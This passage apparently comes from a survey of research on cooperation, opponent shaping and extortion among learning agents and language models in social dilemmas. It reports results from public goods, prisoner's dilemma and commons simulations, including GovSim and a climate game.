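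The new method was also tested in a simulated orchard with seven players, where apples stop growing back if the players pick too many. Five copies of the trained program shared the orchard with two programs that over-harvest. On a scale where random play scores 0, the new method scored 1.63 and the best of the other methods scored 0.94. This score is for the best of ten training runs. It measures how well the five copies did alongside two over-harvesters whose behaviour was fixed, so it doesn't show whether the copies could change anyone else's behaviour.

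*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, by Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), applies the method to a climate simulation with five companies and three investors. The simulation was not much of a dilemma until they made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective. Programs trained with the method then ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners, including those with a strong built-in preference for green investment.

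Neither study varied the number of players, so their results don't show whether the method avoids the decline that Souly and colleagues found. The formula for groups has a familiar limitation, because a program multiplies its own past success by the sum of the benefits to all its co-players. It therefore becomes kinder or harsher towards everyone at once, regardless of who was responsible.

### When two extortioners learn from each other

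The clearest case of programs learning to extort comes from two-player games. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained programs on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played another learner half the time and a randomly drawn memory-one strategy the other half, and had to work out which kind of opponent it faced from the moves alone.

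These programs learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers left out the random opponents, or told the programs whom they were playing, the result was mutual defection. They then took the process apart:

1. A program trained only against random strategies learned to adapt to each opponent within a single game.
2. The researchers froze that program and trained a new one against it. The new program learned to extort it and took the larger share of the payoffs.
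3. Two programs that had learned to extort then trained against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperating more.

As in the evolving populations described earlier, extortion led to cooperation but did not last. In those populations, extortioners entered groups of defectors by drift, whereas here each extortioner gave the other a reason to cooperate. The programs extorted in the sense that they profited from an opponent's willingness to adapt. Weis and colleagues did not claim that their programs, like ZD strategies, enforce a linear relation between payoffs against every opponent.

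Language models can learn something similar. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to play the prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds at a time. When both trained as ordinary learners, they ended up defecting. When one trained as a shaper, it led the other into play that the shaper could exploit. In a cooperative version of the game, shaping improved both models' results. These two studies did not test whether either result holds with several co-players, who all see the same move.

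### Language models in group games

Researchers have also put language models into group dilemmas without training them for it, usually by describing the rules in a prompt. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game with *r* = 1.6. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens to contribute or keep. It also chose between a group whose members could reward and fine each other and a group without this option. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if no one contributed.

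| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Average payoff per round | Share contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | not given | not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
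| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models built for step-by-step reasoning cooperate less. But across the three versions of o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort, while payoffs fell. Contributions of 12.6 would bring an average payoff of about 47.5 without fines, so the high-effort version lost more than 10 tokens per round to fines.

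The agents' labels changed every round, so the agents could respond to the group but couldn't recognise an individual free-rider. The experiment measures how much the models cooperated, but it doesn't establish that any of them followed a reciprocal rule.

Groups of language models also struggle to sustain a shared resource. In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, agents decide how much to take from a fishery, a pasture or a similar resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to think through the long-term effects of taking too much. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger commercial models did better.

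Newer models have not solved the problem. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested eight models in a version of GovSim, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. In one of its games, simulations lasted from an average of 2.8 rounds with Qwen 3.5 Flash to 10.8 with Sonnet 4.5.

Whether models respond to each other at all is a separate question. Teo ran a ten-round public goods game with four copies of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Human contributions decline in this game, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size. The models cooperated more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end, but they did not defect in the last round when the prompt had announced it. Other models did defect in a benchmark of 25 models and 38 games that Teo describes,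 where cooperation collapsed in the final round of games with a known length.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using the rules of Milinski's six-player climate game and varying the probability of disaster from 0 to 1. They chose the kind of model that companies might deploy in large numbers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. None of these studies covers the most capable models available at the end of 2026.

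When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed roughly the fair share of 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although this could only lose them money. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced these zero-risk contributions for most of them. With this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. When asked directly, several models correctly identified which choice paid more but still contributed the same amount.

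Each model also played with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the group can't reach the target, and if they always give the maximum, the group reaches it without the model's help. The best reply in both cases is to contribute nothing, but no model did this. Two models kept contributing even after the result was certain.

Suppose five agents contribute exactly 2 units in every round and the sixth does the same until the last round, when it gives nothing. The group ends with 118 units and misses the target of 120. In Milinski and colleagues' groups of six, by contrast, people made up for selfish players in 13 of 15 groups by the third game. An extortioner needs co-players who adjust to what it does, and agents that always give the fair share don't adjust. They lose part of their money to a free-rider as long as the target is within reach, but they won't contribute more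 to make up the shortfall.

Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if agents copied those with higher payoffs. Whoever contributes least in a group always earns at least as much as the others. When the whole population was a single group of six, the model that contributed least therefore won, and fewer groups reached the target. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, a model that gave exactly the fair share did best at moderate and high risk. Population size has the same effect in the theory of generous strategies, which also can't spread when the group is the entire population.
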